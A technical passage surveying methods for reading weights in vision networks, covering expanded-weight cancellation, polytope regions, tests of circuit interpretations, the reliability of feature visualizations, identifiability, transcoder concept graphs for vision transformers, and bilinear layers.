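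The boundary detector 3b:345 ignores polarity in this way. Take two of the high-low frequency detectors that excite it, D₁ with fine texture on the left and D₂ with fine texture on the right, and an earlier neuron F that fires on fine texture:

| | F on the left | F on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from F to D₁ | +1 | −1 |
| Weights from F to D₂ | −1 | +1 |
| Expanded weights to the boundary detector, with +1 from each of D₁ and D₂ | 0 | 0 |

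Fine texture on the left can excite or inhibit the boundary detector, depending on the right side. If the right side is smooth, the texture makes D₁ fire, which excites the detector. If the right side is fine and the left is smooth, adding fine texture on the left weakens D₂, which inhibits the detector. Voss and colleagues show this with conv2d2:89, which has strong weights to the high-low detectors that feed 3b:345 but a washed-out map to 3b:345 itself.

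Partial cancellation is more misleading than full cancellation, because a blank map at least makes the reader suspicious. If the boundary detector had a weight of 1 from D₁ and 0.8 from D₂, its expanded weights from F would be +0.2 and −0.2. Those weights look like a faint high-low frequency detector, and a researcher could mislabel the neuron as one.

Voss and colleagues suggest three ways to recover the lost structure but leave the details for a later article. All three keep the ReLUs in place and use the gradient of the detector's pre-activation with respect to F.

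- *The largest attainable gradient.* Search for the situation in which F excites the detector most. For F on the left this gives +1 instead of 0. The search should be run in the other direction as well, where it gives −1.
- *The gradient on one image.* A boundary with fine texture on the left gives +1 and −1 for the two sides. The reverse boundary gives −1 and +1.
- *Factored gradients.* Collect the gradients from many images and factorize them, as one would factorize weights. Here two cases would emerge, one for each direction.

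Factoring seems the most useful to me because it finds the cases and shows how common each one is. The best case can be an image that never occurs, and a single gradient covers only one image. However, factoring needs a dataset, which reading weights was supposed to avoid.

A quicker check needs no images. Schubert and colleagues mention in a note that they treated positive and negative influences separately when they expanded weights. One way to do this is to sum the positive and negative products across routes separately and report both totals. For F on the left, the totals are +1 and −1, which cancel to give the zero. The totals can exaggerate, however, because the neurons along several positive routes may never fire together.

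### One set of weights for each pattern of firing

The zero in these examples seems wrong rather than approximate because the expanded weights describe a state the network can never be in. Removing the ReLUs amounts to assuming that every intermediate neuron is active, but h₁ is active only if L exceeds R, and h₂ only if R exceeds L, so no input activates both. In the states that do occur, the weights from L and R to y are (+1, −1) when L exceeds R, (−1, +1) when R exceeds L, and zero when they are equal.

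When the set of neurons that are on in a ReLU network is fixed, the network is linear apart from constants, so each neuron's condition for being on is a linear inequality in the input. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs sharing one such on/off pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides. Crossing a side switches a neuron on or off. For a neuron in the first layer, the incoming weights set the direction the side faces and the bias sets its position. Each region has its own set of expanded weights, and the gradient on an image equals the expanded weights for that image's region.

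Black and colleagues proposed interpreting these regions, or groups of neighbouring ones, instead of neurons or directions. They labelled each region with a string of ones and zeros showing which neurons are on and off. Two regions that share a side differ in one neuron's digit, so their linear maps will be similar unless that neuron has unusually large weights. They derived three predictions and tested them partly on a PyTorch version of InceptionV1 that, unlike the original, includes batch normalization, which standardizes each channel's values.

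They expected a direction with several meanings to pass through several regions with one meaning each. They looked for such regions by clustering the activations of one branch of mixed4c at a fixed position, and most clusters had a clear subject, such as one type of animal. This is weak support, because any decent classifier will give similar images similar activations, whether or not the flat sides of polytopes play a role. The directions they found with a standard factorization also mostly had a single meaning across many regions, as someone who thought directions carry meaning would have predicted.

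The next test is more specific to polytopes. If networks use thresholds to keep different things apart, there should be more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To estimate the density of these boundaries, Black and colleagues counted the digits that differed between two images and divided by the distance between their activations. The density was higher between classes in the trained network, but not in an untrained one. The difference was highly statistically significant but only a modest fraction of the average density. It grew towards the output, which makes sense because two photographs of dogs may share few edges but will share fur and a snout.

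The last prediction was about multiplying all of a layer's activations by a growing factor. This keeps their direction the same but eventually changes the classification, for instance from cougar to cheetah. Black and colleagues expected the changes to happen where polytope boundaries were dense. Instead, the boundaries were densest about halfway between zero and the original activations, and many class changes happened far out, where there were few boundaries. They concluded that polytopes mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

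Scale matters here because of the biases. If they were all zero, multiplying the activations by a positive number c could not switch a later neuron on or off, because W·(c·a) has the same sign as W·a. Sharkey made the geometric version of this point in reply to a reader who doubted that networks would rely on polytopes: if every boundary passes through the origin, the regions are essentially directions, so the polytope and direction views can both be right.

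Black and colleagues were unsure whether the approach was worth the effort, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons and they had no way to break a region down into features that someone could understand separately. But the polytope account does describe exactly when expanded weights hold. It also makes the factored gradients of Voss and colleagues look more promising, because grouping images by their gradients groups regions by their linear maps. For 3b:345, a few groups might be enough.

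## How can a reading be tested?

Someone who expects a curve detector can find a curve in a noisy map. In his slides on circuits, Olah asks how researchers can know that they aren't fooling themselves, and he offers two checks: editing a circuit to change what the network does, and rebuilding the circuit by hand.

### Seven kinds of evidence

The hand-written curve network is the last of the seven arguments in *Zoom In* that certain neurons detect curves. Olah and colleagues point out that none of the arguments is specific to curves, and they offer the set as a general toolkit. Each argument can expose a different mistake:

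| Evidence | A false reading it would expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | "Clock detector", for a neuron that needs only the curved rim | Weaker causes of firing |
| Dataset examples | A name that fits the optimized image but not the photographs | Features that nearly always occur together, such as snouts and dog heads |
| Synthetic stimuli | "Curve detector", for a neuron that responds equally well to straight lines | Anything nobody thought to draw |
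| Joint tuning | A supposed family whose members detect different things | A mistake common to the whole family |
| Implementation | "Car detector", for a neuron that gets no excitation from wheels or windows | Mislabeled inputs, and the combined effect of small weights |
| Use | "Curve detector", for a neuron that mainly excites fur detectors | Side jobs that depend on weak outgoing weights |
| Hand-written replacement | An algorithm with a missing step | A different algorithm with the same outputs |

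The seven arguments aren't independent, because those based on weights depend on labels for the connected neurons, and these labels usually come from feature visualization and dataset examples.

Some of the evidence also becomes harder to collect in later layers. A short program can draw curves, but synthetic dog heads require a 3D model. A late neuron's weights are as easy to look up as an early one's, so Olah and colleagues expect arguments from circuits to be especially useful for high-level features. But late neurons' inputs also tend to be harder to name.

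Researchers who studied the curve neurons conclude that any cause of firing other than curves must be rare or weak, but they don't claim to have ruled out other causes.

### Could such an account turn out to be wrong?

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues that accounts of single neurons too rarely make claims that evidence could prove wrong, and that a striking picture makes people feel they understand a network whether or not it represents the network faithfully. One of the paper's examples is a neuron that responds to random noise. The neuron's optimal image may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise that normally excites it.

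They show how to strengthen a hypothesis in steps. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" can't be falsified, because "foundation" is undefined. Predicting that we should find feature-selective neurons is testable, but success would show only that they exist. A better version predicts that removing such neurons will lower accuracy. The strongest version predicts where accuracy will fall and by how much. For example, removing curve neurons should harm the recognition of round objects in proportion to how selective each neuron is. This version can also be compared with a rival hypothesis, which predicts more harm from removing a curve direction spread over several neurons.

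Leavitt and Morcos cite experiments in which neurons that strongly preferred certain classes were no more important to a network than neurons without clear preferences. In their own work, training networks to avoid class selectivity did little harm and sometimes improved performance. These results matter less for curve detectors, because class selectivity measures how much a neuron's response differs between labels such as "beagle" and "teapot". A good curve detector could easily score low, since clocks, cups and wheels all contain curves.

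The charge that these readings are unfalsifiable is harder to dismiss. Researchers blamed labelling errors and noise for the 45% of 3b:379's output that didn't come from labelled curves. They may be right, but it isn't clear what percentage would have changed their minds. Researchers can also excuse a failed prediction by pointing to polysemantic neurons or unexplained small weights.

Olah and colleagues had already given a reply in *Zoom In*, published seven months earlier. They agree that claims about a whole network are hard to make precise, but argue that a circuit is small enough to study rigorously. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will change. For the smallest circuits, the prediction can be worked out mathematically. If we zero the bar detector's left-column weights from R, its pre-activation must rise from −10 to −7 for a dark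 gap and stay at 2 for a bright bar.

Researchers can learn little about a network's overall behaviour from correct predictions about one circuit unless they can break that behaviour down into circuits.

### Designing an edit

To test a reading, a researcher has to use the neurons' labels to predict which kinds of image an edit to the weights will affect. If the researcher instead records a neuron's inputs on an image, removes a weight, and calculates the new pre-activation, the result will be right in adjacent layers even if every label is wrong, because it follows from the definition of a weighted sum.

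Removing the right-facing dog-head detector was a test of this kind, but a coarse one, because it removed a neuron along with all its connections. A more precise test could check whether inhibition really is what removes the echo in mixed3b. For 3b:379, it could go as follows:

1. Write down the prediction. Without the inhibition from early detectors of the opposite orientation, the pre-activation should rise a lot for curves 180 degrees off and only slightly for curves at the preferred orientation. The rival account is that these weights hold the neuron down in general, so the rise should be similar at every orientation.
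2. Isolate the connection. The 96 neurons in the 5x5 branch share one bottleneck, and editing it would affect them all. Give 3b:379 a private copy of the bottleneck channels, and check that this alone changes nothing.
3. In the copy, set the weights from the chosen early detectors to zero.
4. In a fresh copy, make a control edit of equal size. Remove inhibitory inputs that should have nothing to do with the echo, such as texture detectors, choosing them so that the average pre-activation over ordinary photographs rises by the same amount. Repeat this with several sets of inputs.
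5. Measure the pre-activation for drawn curves at every orientation. The output alone won't do, because it could stay at zero even after a large rise.
6. Repeat the test for the other nine neurons. The orientation at which the effect peaks should turn with each neuron's preferred orientation.

An invented neuron shows why the control is useful. It has five cells along its curve. In each cell, it has a weight of +1 from an arch detector and −0.5 from each of two others, a bowl detector and a texture detector. The arch detector fires at 1 for arches, 0.2 for bowls and 0.4 for texture. The bowl detector fires at 0.2 for arches, 1 for bowls and 0.4 for texture. The texture detector fires only for texture, at 1. For simplicity, the two edits in this example remove the same total weight.

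| Pre-activation for | Arch | Bowl | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 4.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Bowl detector removed | 5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Texture detector removed | 4.5 | −1.5 | 1 |

Each edit makes the neuron respond to the image that the edit's name predicts, while the other unwanted response stays at zero after the ReLU. If removing the texture detector had also made the neuron respond to bowls, the bowl result would be poor evidence for the explanation of the echo.

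A negative result would be harder to interpret. Several inputs may prevent the echo, so it might not appear even after one set of inhibitory weights is removed. Leavitt and Morcos raise another problem with removing parts of a trained network. The network was trained with those parts present, so removing them can't show whether it needed to learn them. That matters less here, because the aim is to explain how InceptionV1 works rather than which parts it needed to learn.

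### How good are the labels?

These tests depend on the names given to neurons, so the methods used to choose those names need testing too. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether images that excite a channel in InceptionV1 help people predict its response. Ten participants saw either optimized images or real photographs that activate the channel most and least, and then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly.

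Optimized images helped a lot, but photographs helped more. The result was the same in a second experiment with 23 people, who scored 72% with optimized images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and hand-picking channels for their clear visualizations made no significant difference.

Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that explanations of a network are mainly meant to cover its behaviour on natural images. Optimized images might still be better at separating what activates a neuron from what usually appears with it, such as a dog's eye from the rest of its face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They covered part of a photograph with a square in one of two places and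 asked crowdworkers, fifty in each condition, which version activated the neuron more.

| Example images | Choosing the right photograph (2020) | Choosing the right covered version (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

Even with no examples, people could often guess that covering the main object would matter. A simple rule based on that guess scored 63%, and people who saw optimized images scored about four percentage points higher. The covering square had a fixed size and couldn't isolate every feature, which may have hidden some of the optimized images' value. Still, if these images gave people special insight into causes, they should have beaten photographs on this task.

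The most worrying result for reading weights is that people judge a unit's response less accurately when the test images are less extreme. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Photographs were more helpful examples than optimized images in every network where they compared the two. For two networks, they made the task harder by drawing the strongly activating test image from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as examples and fell almost to chance with optimized images.

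A neuron's weighted sum includes its inputs at every level of activation, so a name that fits only an input's strongest 1% of activations may not describe what that input usually contributes. If "snout detector" is accurate only for an input's strongest activations, a positive weight from that input isn't good evidence that ordinary snouts excite the later neuron.

These studies tested what people could predict after looking at some pictures for a few seconds. Researchers who name a neuron may spend hours on it and use several methods, so their names should be better. But the published diagrams rely on readers understanding the inputs at a glance from feature visualizations.

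### Can an optimized image be right about the wrong thing?

A feature visualization could also mislead a careful person, because the network may process it differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone can cause this deliberately. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that makes a neuron respond to feathers in photographs while its feature visualization shows a doughnut.

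Let F be an existing feather neuron and D a doughnut neuron. Let E be a classifier that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image, and let *k* be a very large number. The circuit can then work like this:

B = max(0, D − k·E)

C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, the large negative term silences B, so A equals F. For an optimized image, it silences C, so A equals D. When Geirhos and colleagues did this to every neuron in the last layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Tracing the weights back from A would reveal the link to the doughnut neuron, so reading the implementation offers some protection against this trick.

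A milder version of the problem might arise naturally in a network nobody has tampered with, such as the InceptionV1 of the case studies. To check, Geirhos and colleagues compared the unaltered network's activations for photographs of a class with its activations for the optimized image for that class. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimized images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and similarity rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, the activations for a visualization of a cat were about as similar to those for a photograph of a pizza as to those for a photograph of a cat.

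This test covered only the last layer, where each neuron has a known class, so it doesn't show that the visualizations of curve detectors are unreliable. It does give direct reason for caution with late neurons, because the earlier neurons that drive a dog-head detector on its optimized image may not be the ones that drive it on photographs. One could check this by multiplying the weights by the activations for both kinds of image and seeing whether the same inputs contribute most.

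Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the most and least exciting images can't, in general, tell us how a neuron responds to anything else. Two neurons with two inputs between 0 and 1 are enough to see why:

f(x, y) = 0.9x + 0.1y

g(x, y) = 0.1x + 0.9y

Neurons f and g both reach their maximum of 1 when inputs x and y are 1, and their minimum of 0 when x and y are 0. Perfect visualizations of the two neurons would therefore be identical. But when only x is active, f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1. If we know what x and y are, the weights immediately show this difference, which the visualizations do not.

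They advise using feature visualization to explore rather than to confirm, and combining it with other methods such as dataset examples. The case studies differ in how well they meet this standard. Researchers measured responses to controlled drawings for 3b:379 and the frequency factors, but a typical diagram gives the reader only a picture for many of its inputs.

### When several explanations fit

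Even with correct labels, more than one explanation may pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) use the statistical term *identifiability* for whether exactly one explanation meets a set of criteria. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed the XOR of two inputs perfectly.

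Researchers have tried two common strategies. The first is to look for a part of the network that gives the same answers as the whole, and then interpret its neurons as logic gates. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They test a match by replacing an intermediate value, in both the algorithm and the network, with the value it would have for another input, and checking whether the outputs still agree.

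Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several parts of the network reproduced its behaviour without error, and the same part could be interpreted in several ways. Different algorithms matched the network perfectly under replacement, and the same algorithm could match it in several places.

An invented network shows how this affects someone reading weights. Its inputs, *a* and *b*, are 0 or 1, and it has four hidden neurons:

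h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

h₃ = max(0, a − b)

h₄ = max(0, b − a)

y = 0.6 · (h₁ − 2h₂) + 0.4 · (h₃ + h₄)

We count the answer as "yes" if y is above 0.2.

| a | b | From h₁ and h₂ | From h₃ and h₄ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair of hidden neurons computes XOR on its own. We would describe the network as checking for at least one active input and ruling out two if we read only h₁ and h₂, but as detecting each case where only one input is active and accepting either if we read only h₃ and h₄. Removing one pair leaves every output unchanged, so if we tested only the outputs, we could dismiss half of the mechanism as irrelevant.

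The complete weights show that the network does both, but leaving some out can mislead. A diagram of the two largest weights into y would show only h₁ and h₂, and the explanation based on it would still reproduce every answer. Diagrams of the top fifty inputs to a neuron in InceptionV1 carry the same risk.

Even complete weights leave some ambiguity, because they don't determine how activations map to concepts. The neuron h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If any positive activation counts as "on", it is an OR, but if only 2 counts, it is an AND. How later neurons use its output may narrow the choice, but Méloux and colleagues found that several consistent interpretations can remain.

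It is unclear how far this applies to larger networks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail, whereas an explanation of a curve detector has to match its responses to many thousands of images. But a larger network also has far more parts that might reproduce a given behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. We could accept any explanation that lets us predict or control the network, without requiring it to be unique. If we want a unique explanation, perhaps because understanding seems to require one, we could adopt stricter criteria. We could also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

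The pragmatic reply is enough for some purposes, but not for a claim about how a neuron is built, because the two accounts of the XOR network describe different mechanisms. For that claim, the named inputs should meet a stricter criterion and account for the neuron's pre-activation, not just for whether it fires. In the XOR network, the explanation based on h₁ and h₂ predicts every answer correctly but accounts for only 60% of y.

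## Can weights be read in newer vision models, and without hand work?

Nick Cammarata and his co-workers spent months on ten curve neurons in InceptionV1, a small network from 2014 with about 10,000 neurons. At that rate, a large team would need years to study the whole network, and current vision models are much bigger. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), Kwon, Lee and Choi call manual analysis impractical for large models.

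Vision transformers add a problem that more staff wouldn't solve. A model such as ViT-B/16 carries a list of numbers for each of an image's 196 patches through its layers. This running list is the residual stream. In each layer, an attention step adds information from other patches, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each patch separately. One attention head adds the following to patch *p*:

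Σ_q A(p, q) · M · x(q)

Here x(q) is the list for patch *q*, M is a matrix fixed by training, and A(p, q) is the share of *p*'s attention that goes to *q*. The network computes A for each image from the contents of the patches. In a convolution, W[d, i, j] fixes how much a feature one cell to the left counts in every image. In a transformer, M fixes what the head would carry over, but how much it carries and from where depends on the image, so no fixed map could show a band of excitation along a curve.

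The MLP is easier to read because it applies the same fixed weights at every patch, like a 1x1 convolution. Automated weight reading in transformers has therefore concentrated on MLPs.

### Concept graphs from transcoder weights

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all the MLPs of a vision transformer at once. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues had developed this kind of transcoder for language models. For the MLP in layer *l*, with input x^l, it computes

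z^l = φ(W_enc^l · x^l)

ŷ^l = Σ_{l' ≤ l} W_dec^{l'→l} · z^{l'}

The first line gives the activations of the transcoder's features. The function φ sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The second line predicts the MLP's output at a given layer from the features of that layer and all earlier ones, so a feature can write to many layers.

Training penalizes errors in the predicted outputs, overall feature activity, and features that never fire. Chen and colleagues trained transcoders for DINO, which learned from images without labels, for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and for two versions of CLIP. They used 250 million tokens from ImageNet photographs. Each token is either one image patch or the extra slot where the transformer collects information about the whole image. They settled on 6,144 features per layer, with about 35 active at a time. Using more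 features and letting more of them be active at once approximated the MLPs better, but made each feature less likely to have a single meaning.

The graph's edges come from the same rule as the weights between sparse autoencoder features, with the decoder of the earlier feature and the encoder of the later one:

w(s → t) = (Σ_l d_{s,l}) · e_t

The vector d_{s,l} is what feature *s* writes to layer *l*, e_t holds the encoder weights of feature *t*, and the sum runs over the layers between the two. Suppose the residual stream has three numbers per patch, and *s* writes (1, 0, 0.5) in one layer and (0.5, 0, 0) in the next. If the encoder weights of *t* are (2, −1, 0), the edge is (1.5, 0, 0.5) · (2, −1, 0) = 3. One unit of activity in *s* raises the pre-activation of *t* by 3, provided nothing rescales the stream in between.

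This formula contains no spatial offset. It gives a feature's effect on later features in the same patch and omits any effect that attention carries to other patches. A graph can therefore link "wheels" and "windows" to "school bus" but cannot show that the windows belong above the wheels. That arrangement was easy to see in the weights of InceptionV1's car detector.

Chen and colleagues found that many large edges joined features that rarely fire together, as one would expect from interference. They therefore multiplied each edge by the frequency with which both features are active:

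ŵ(s → t) = P(s and t both active) · w(s → t)

After the correction, an edge of 4 between features that occur together 0.1% of the time becomes 0.004, and an edge of 0.5 between features that occur together 5% of the time becomes 0.025, so the second edge ranks higher. Only the raw weights are independent of the input, although Chen and colleagues describe the resulting graph that way too. The frequencies come from a dataset, and another dataset could put the edges in a different order. The correction also ranks lower some real connections that matter a great deal on a few images.

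The full graph is too large to look at, so Chen and colleagues extract a readable part of it. They run the transformer on images of one class, take the most active features in the last layer, and work backwards, adding the few earlier features with the strongest edges at each step. A person then names the features from the photographs that activate them most.

### Do the edges find what matters?

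For each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues took the ten earlier features with the largest edges in the graph and held them at their average activation. They then measured how often the transformer still classified images correctly:

| Features held at their average | CLIP | DINO | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random ones | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
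| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by co-activation alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by the product of the two | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Ranking by raw weights alone finds features that matter, since removing them lowers the score by 9 to 12 points. The product does much better in CLIP and in the transformer trained on labels, and ranking by co-activation alone does much worse than the product, so the weights add information that the co-activation statistics lack. The result for DINO is weaker. The random row is a weak baseline, because most of the thousands of features are inactive on any given image, and the rise from 0.60 to 0.66 in CLIP suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

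The experiment tests features, though, not the connections between them. If "wheels" is important for recognizing buses, removing it will hurt recognition whether or not it acts through the later feature that the graph connects it to. To test an edge, one would remove only what *s* contributes to *t* and check that *t* falls by the predicted amount on the predicted images.

One application shows how hard it is to separate interference from mechanism. Chen and colleagues looked for spurious cues, which a network relies on although they don't belong to the class. They searched for features with a large weight to a class's main feature but little co-activation on images of that class. They found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, both of which agree with earlier research. But a large weight between features that seldom coincide is also the typical sign of interference,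 which is why the edges were corrected. A newly found cue would need a separate check, such as adding a bird feeder to photographs of other birds.

Chen and colleagues also build graphs for single images, using each feature's activation times the gradient of the later feature. On CLIP, these graphs preserved the class score 24.4% better on average than graphs from sparse autoencoders of the same size. They used the graphs on a dataset of birds in which waterbirds usually appear over water. When they removed features that appeared in the graph for only one kind of background, accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 98% to 95%. Removing randomly chosen active features instead lowered accuracy on waterbirds over land to 22%. Because these graphs depend on activations, the results aren't evidence that the weights alone can be read.

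Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoders mainly capture the MLPs, that people still have to interpret the concepts, and that the global graphs don't fully capture causal relations. A more basic difference from reading InceptionV1 is that the weights in the graph belong to the transcoder. It may compute similar outputs to the transformer's MLPs in a different way, just as the hand-written curve detectors might have worked differently from the learned ones.

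### Finding circuits from activations instead

Kwon and colleagues avoid weights altogether. Their method starts from one image and picks the neurons whose activation on it ranks in the top 1% across a dataset. It then follows each of them forward:

1. Set the neuron to zero and measure how far each neuron in the next layer falls. If a neuron rises instead, count the change as zero. Divide by the total so that the scores add up to 1.
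2. Take the images that most excite the first neuron and compute what share of them also most excite the later one.
3. Connect the two neurons if both scores are high enough, and continue from the later neuron until nothing more qualifies.

The method requires overlap because a neuron can strongly affect another without any evident relation in meaning. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet50, including ones for flags, a clock and the sky behind the board.

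Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits on 100 ImageNet images by silencing all the neurons in them. This lowered the output score by an average of 8.6 across four convolutional networks, compared with 2.4 for random neurons and 1.7 for the same number of neurons outside the circuits. In a study with 33 people, over 90% found the connections between neurons appropriate. The method can also help diagnose errors. ResNet50 had mistaken a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball, and silencing a circuit related to soccer balls raised the score for the correct breed.

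This method has an advantage over the transcoder graphs because it measures the network's own neurons. It also includes the effects of attention, because it runs everything between two layers. But it describes one image at a time, and its rule of ignoring rises excludes all inhibition.

The earlier example of an arch detector shows what this costs. Removing the early bowl detector raised its output from 4.5 to 5 on an arch and from 0 to 1 on a bowl, and the method counts both increases as zero. The connection that stops the neuron from responding to bowls would not appear in a circuit for any image, although it would be plain in a signed map of the weights. (The overlap requirement would probably exclude it as well, since arches and bowls excite different neurons.)

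### Layers without an element-wise non-linearity

One can also build networks whose weights are easier to read, rather than develop better tools for existing networks. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies layers that compute two weighted sums for every neuron and multiply them. Many current language models use similar "gated" layers, which pass one of the two sums through a non-linear function before multiplying. A bilinear layer omits that function.

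For input **x**, with the two sets of weights **w**_a and **v**_a, neuron *a* gives

g_a(**x**) = (**w**_a · **x**)(**v**_a · **x**) = Σ_i Σ_j w_ai · v_aj · x_i · x_j

Every term is a fixed weight times a product of two inputs. To study an output that combines several neurons, such as the score for the digit 5, add up the neurons' contributions with the output's weights u_a:

Σ_a u_a · g_a(**x**) = **x**ᵀQ**x**, where Q = ½ Σ_a u_a (**w**_a **v**_aᵀ + **v**_a **w**_aᵀ)

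Averaging the two orders makes Q symmetric and changes nothing, because x_i·x_j equals x_j·x_i. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors **e**_k with real eigenvalues λ_k, and writing Q in terms of them gives

**x**ᵀQ**x** = Σ_k λ_k (**e**_k · **x**)²

The output is now a sum of terms, each containing the squared match between the input and only one pattern. The sign of λ_k determines whether a term is added or subtracted. The formula is exact for every input.

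A neuron that multiplies L by R is the simplest case, and it computes an AND, since the product is zero unless both inputs are active. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue ½ and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue −½, so

L·R = ¼(L + R)² − ¼(L − R)²

This gives 1 − 0 = 1 if both inputs are 1, and ¼ − ¼ = 0 if only L is 1. The formula also handles the kind of cancellation that made expanded weights useless for |L − R|. The bilinear counterpart, (L − R)², has a single eigenvector, (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2.

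An eigenvector has as many entries as the input, so for an image classifier we can draw it as an image. Its overall sign doesn't matter because its dot product with the input is squared. Matching the pattern's positive regions therefore has the same effect as an equally strong match to its negative regions, and matches to both cancel. The eigenvalue's sign determines whether the pattern raises or lowers the output.

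### What the eigenvectors show

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). For the digit 5, all but a few of the 512 eigenvalues were near zero. The two most important positive patterns detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. A negative pattern detects an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 has its horizontal stroke. For clothes, the patterns are mostly local edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

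Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Separately trained networks also learned similar patterns, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between their top eigenvectors. Both results suggest that the patterns aren't accidents of one training run.

In networks trained without added noise, the eigenvectors put a lot of weight on isolated pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Without running the network, Pearce and colleagues used this to construct by hand a faint mask confined to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of the images. Adding it to the digits made the network misclassify them as the intended digit much more often than a scrambled mask did. The weights alone determined both the change to the image and the predicted mistake, and readings of InceptionV1 mostly lack this kind of test.

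Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle with a known answer, in which a network outputs "true" if an image resembles one particular picture of a 1, or its negative, and "false" otherwise. Earlier researchers had solved it for a conventional network using several methods, knowledge of the dataset and a hint. The bilinear version had one large eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector was the target picture. However, Pearce and colleagues had to train a new network, since the method doesn't work on the original one.

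In language modelling, bilinear layers do better than ordinary ReLU layers and almost as well as the best gated ones. When Pearce and colleagues compared them with gated layers, the loss was equal for the same training time and marginally worse for the same amount of data. The bigger practical drawback is that, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out, deployed language models still use gated layers by default, and a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) tries an alternative activation function and reports that, on MNIST, the first few eigenvectors for a digit still dominate and help explain classifications.

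Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular even when the useful features aren't, and better training won't change this. Suppose an output is (**a** · **x**)² + (**b** · **x**)², where **a** and **b** are equally strong stroke patterns that partly overlap. The eigenvectors then point along **a** + **b** and **a** − **b**, neither of which is one of the original strokes. Pearce and colleagues warn that an eigenvector isn't guaranteed to have a single meaning, particularly when many eigenvalues are large. In deep networks, one also needs meaningful output directions to start from, and they took these from sparse autoencoders, which depend on data.

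### Bilinear convolutions

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) extends the method to convolutions by multiplying the outputs of two of them. For a K × K window over *n* channels, the input to the formula is the whole patch of nK² numbers. Each eigenvector is an "eigenfilter" with one K × K signed map per channel, like the maps in InceptionV1. Flipping every sign in an eigenfilter changes nothing, so only the relative signs and the eigenvalue matter, and a positive cell no longer means excitation by itself.

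They trained agents to play four simple video games, and the bilinear agent matched or occasionally beat a similar one with ReLUs. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, they trained a linear classifier on the agent's activations to detect cheese at one location, then decomposed the layer before the classifier. The top positive eigenfilter responded most strongly at the cheese but also responded to other things, and the top negative one reduced those other responses.

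Each channel multiplies just two weighted sums, so its Q has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, as in the L·R example. Keeping two eigenfilters per channel in every convolution therefore discards nothing and, as expected, this fully restored the agent's performance. The agent also solved nearly all mazes with a single eigenvector for each action, which is more informative because the actions had many sizeable eigenvalues.

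Handwritten digits and cartoon mazes are very different from photographs. A bilinear network trained on ImageNet would be a better comparison with InceptionV1, because one could look for curve detectors and check whether their eigenfilters follow the curve.

### What language models say about the same assumptions

Researchers have tested some assumptions behind weight reading more extensively in language models. Golimblevskaia and colleagues don't give an overall rate for how often strong transcoder weights match active connections. They do report the share of features for which they could read a description in terms of individual words from the weights and confirm it by running the model. This share was 58.8% in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

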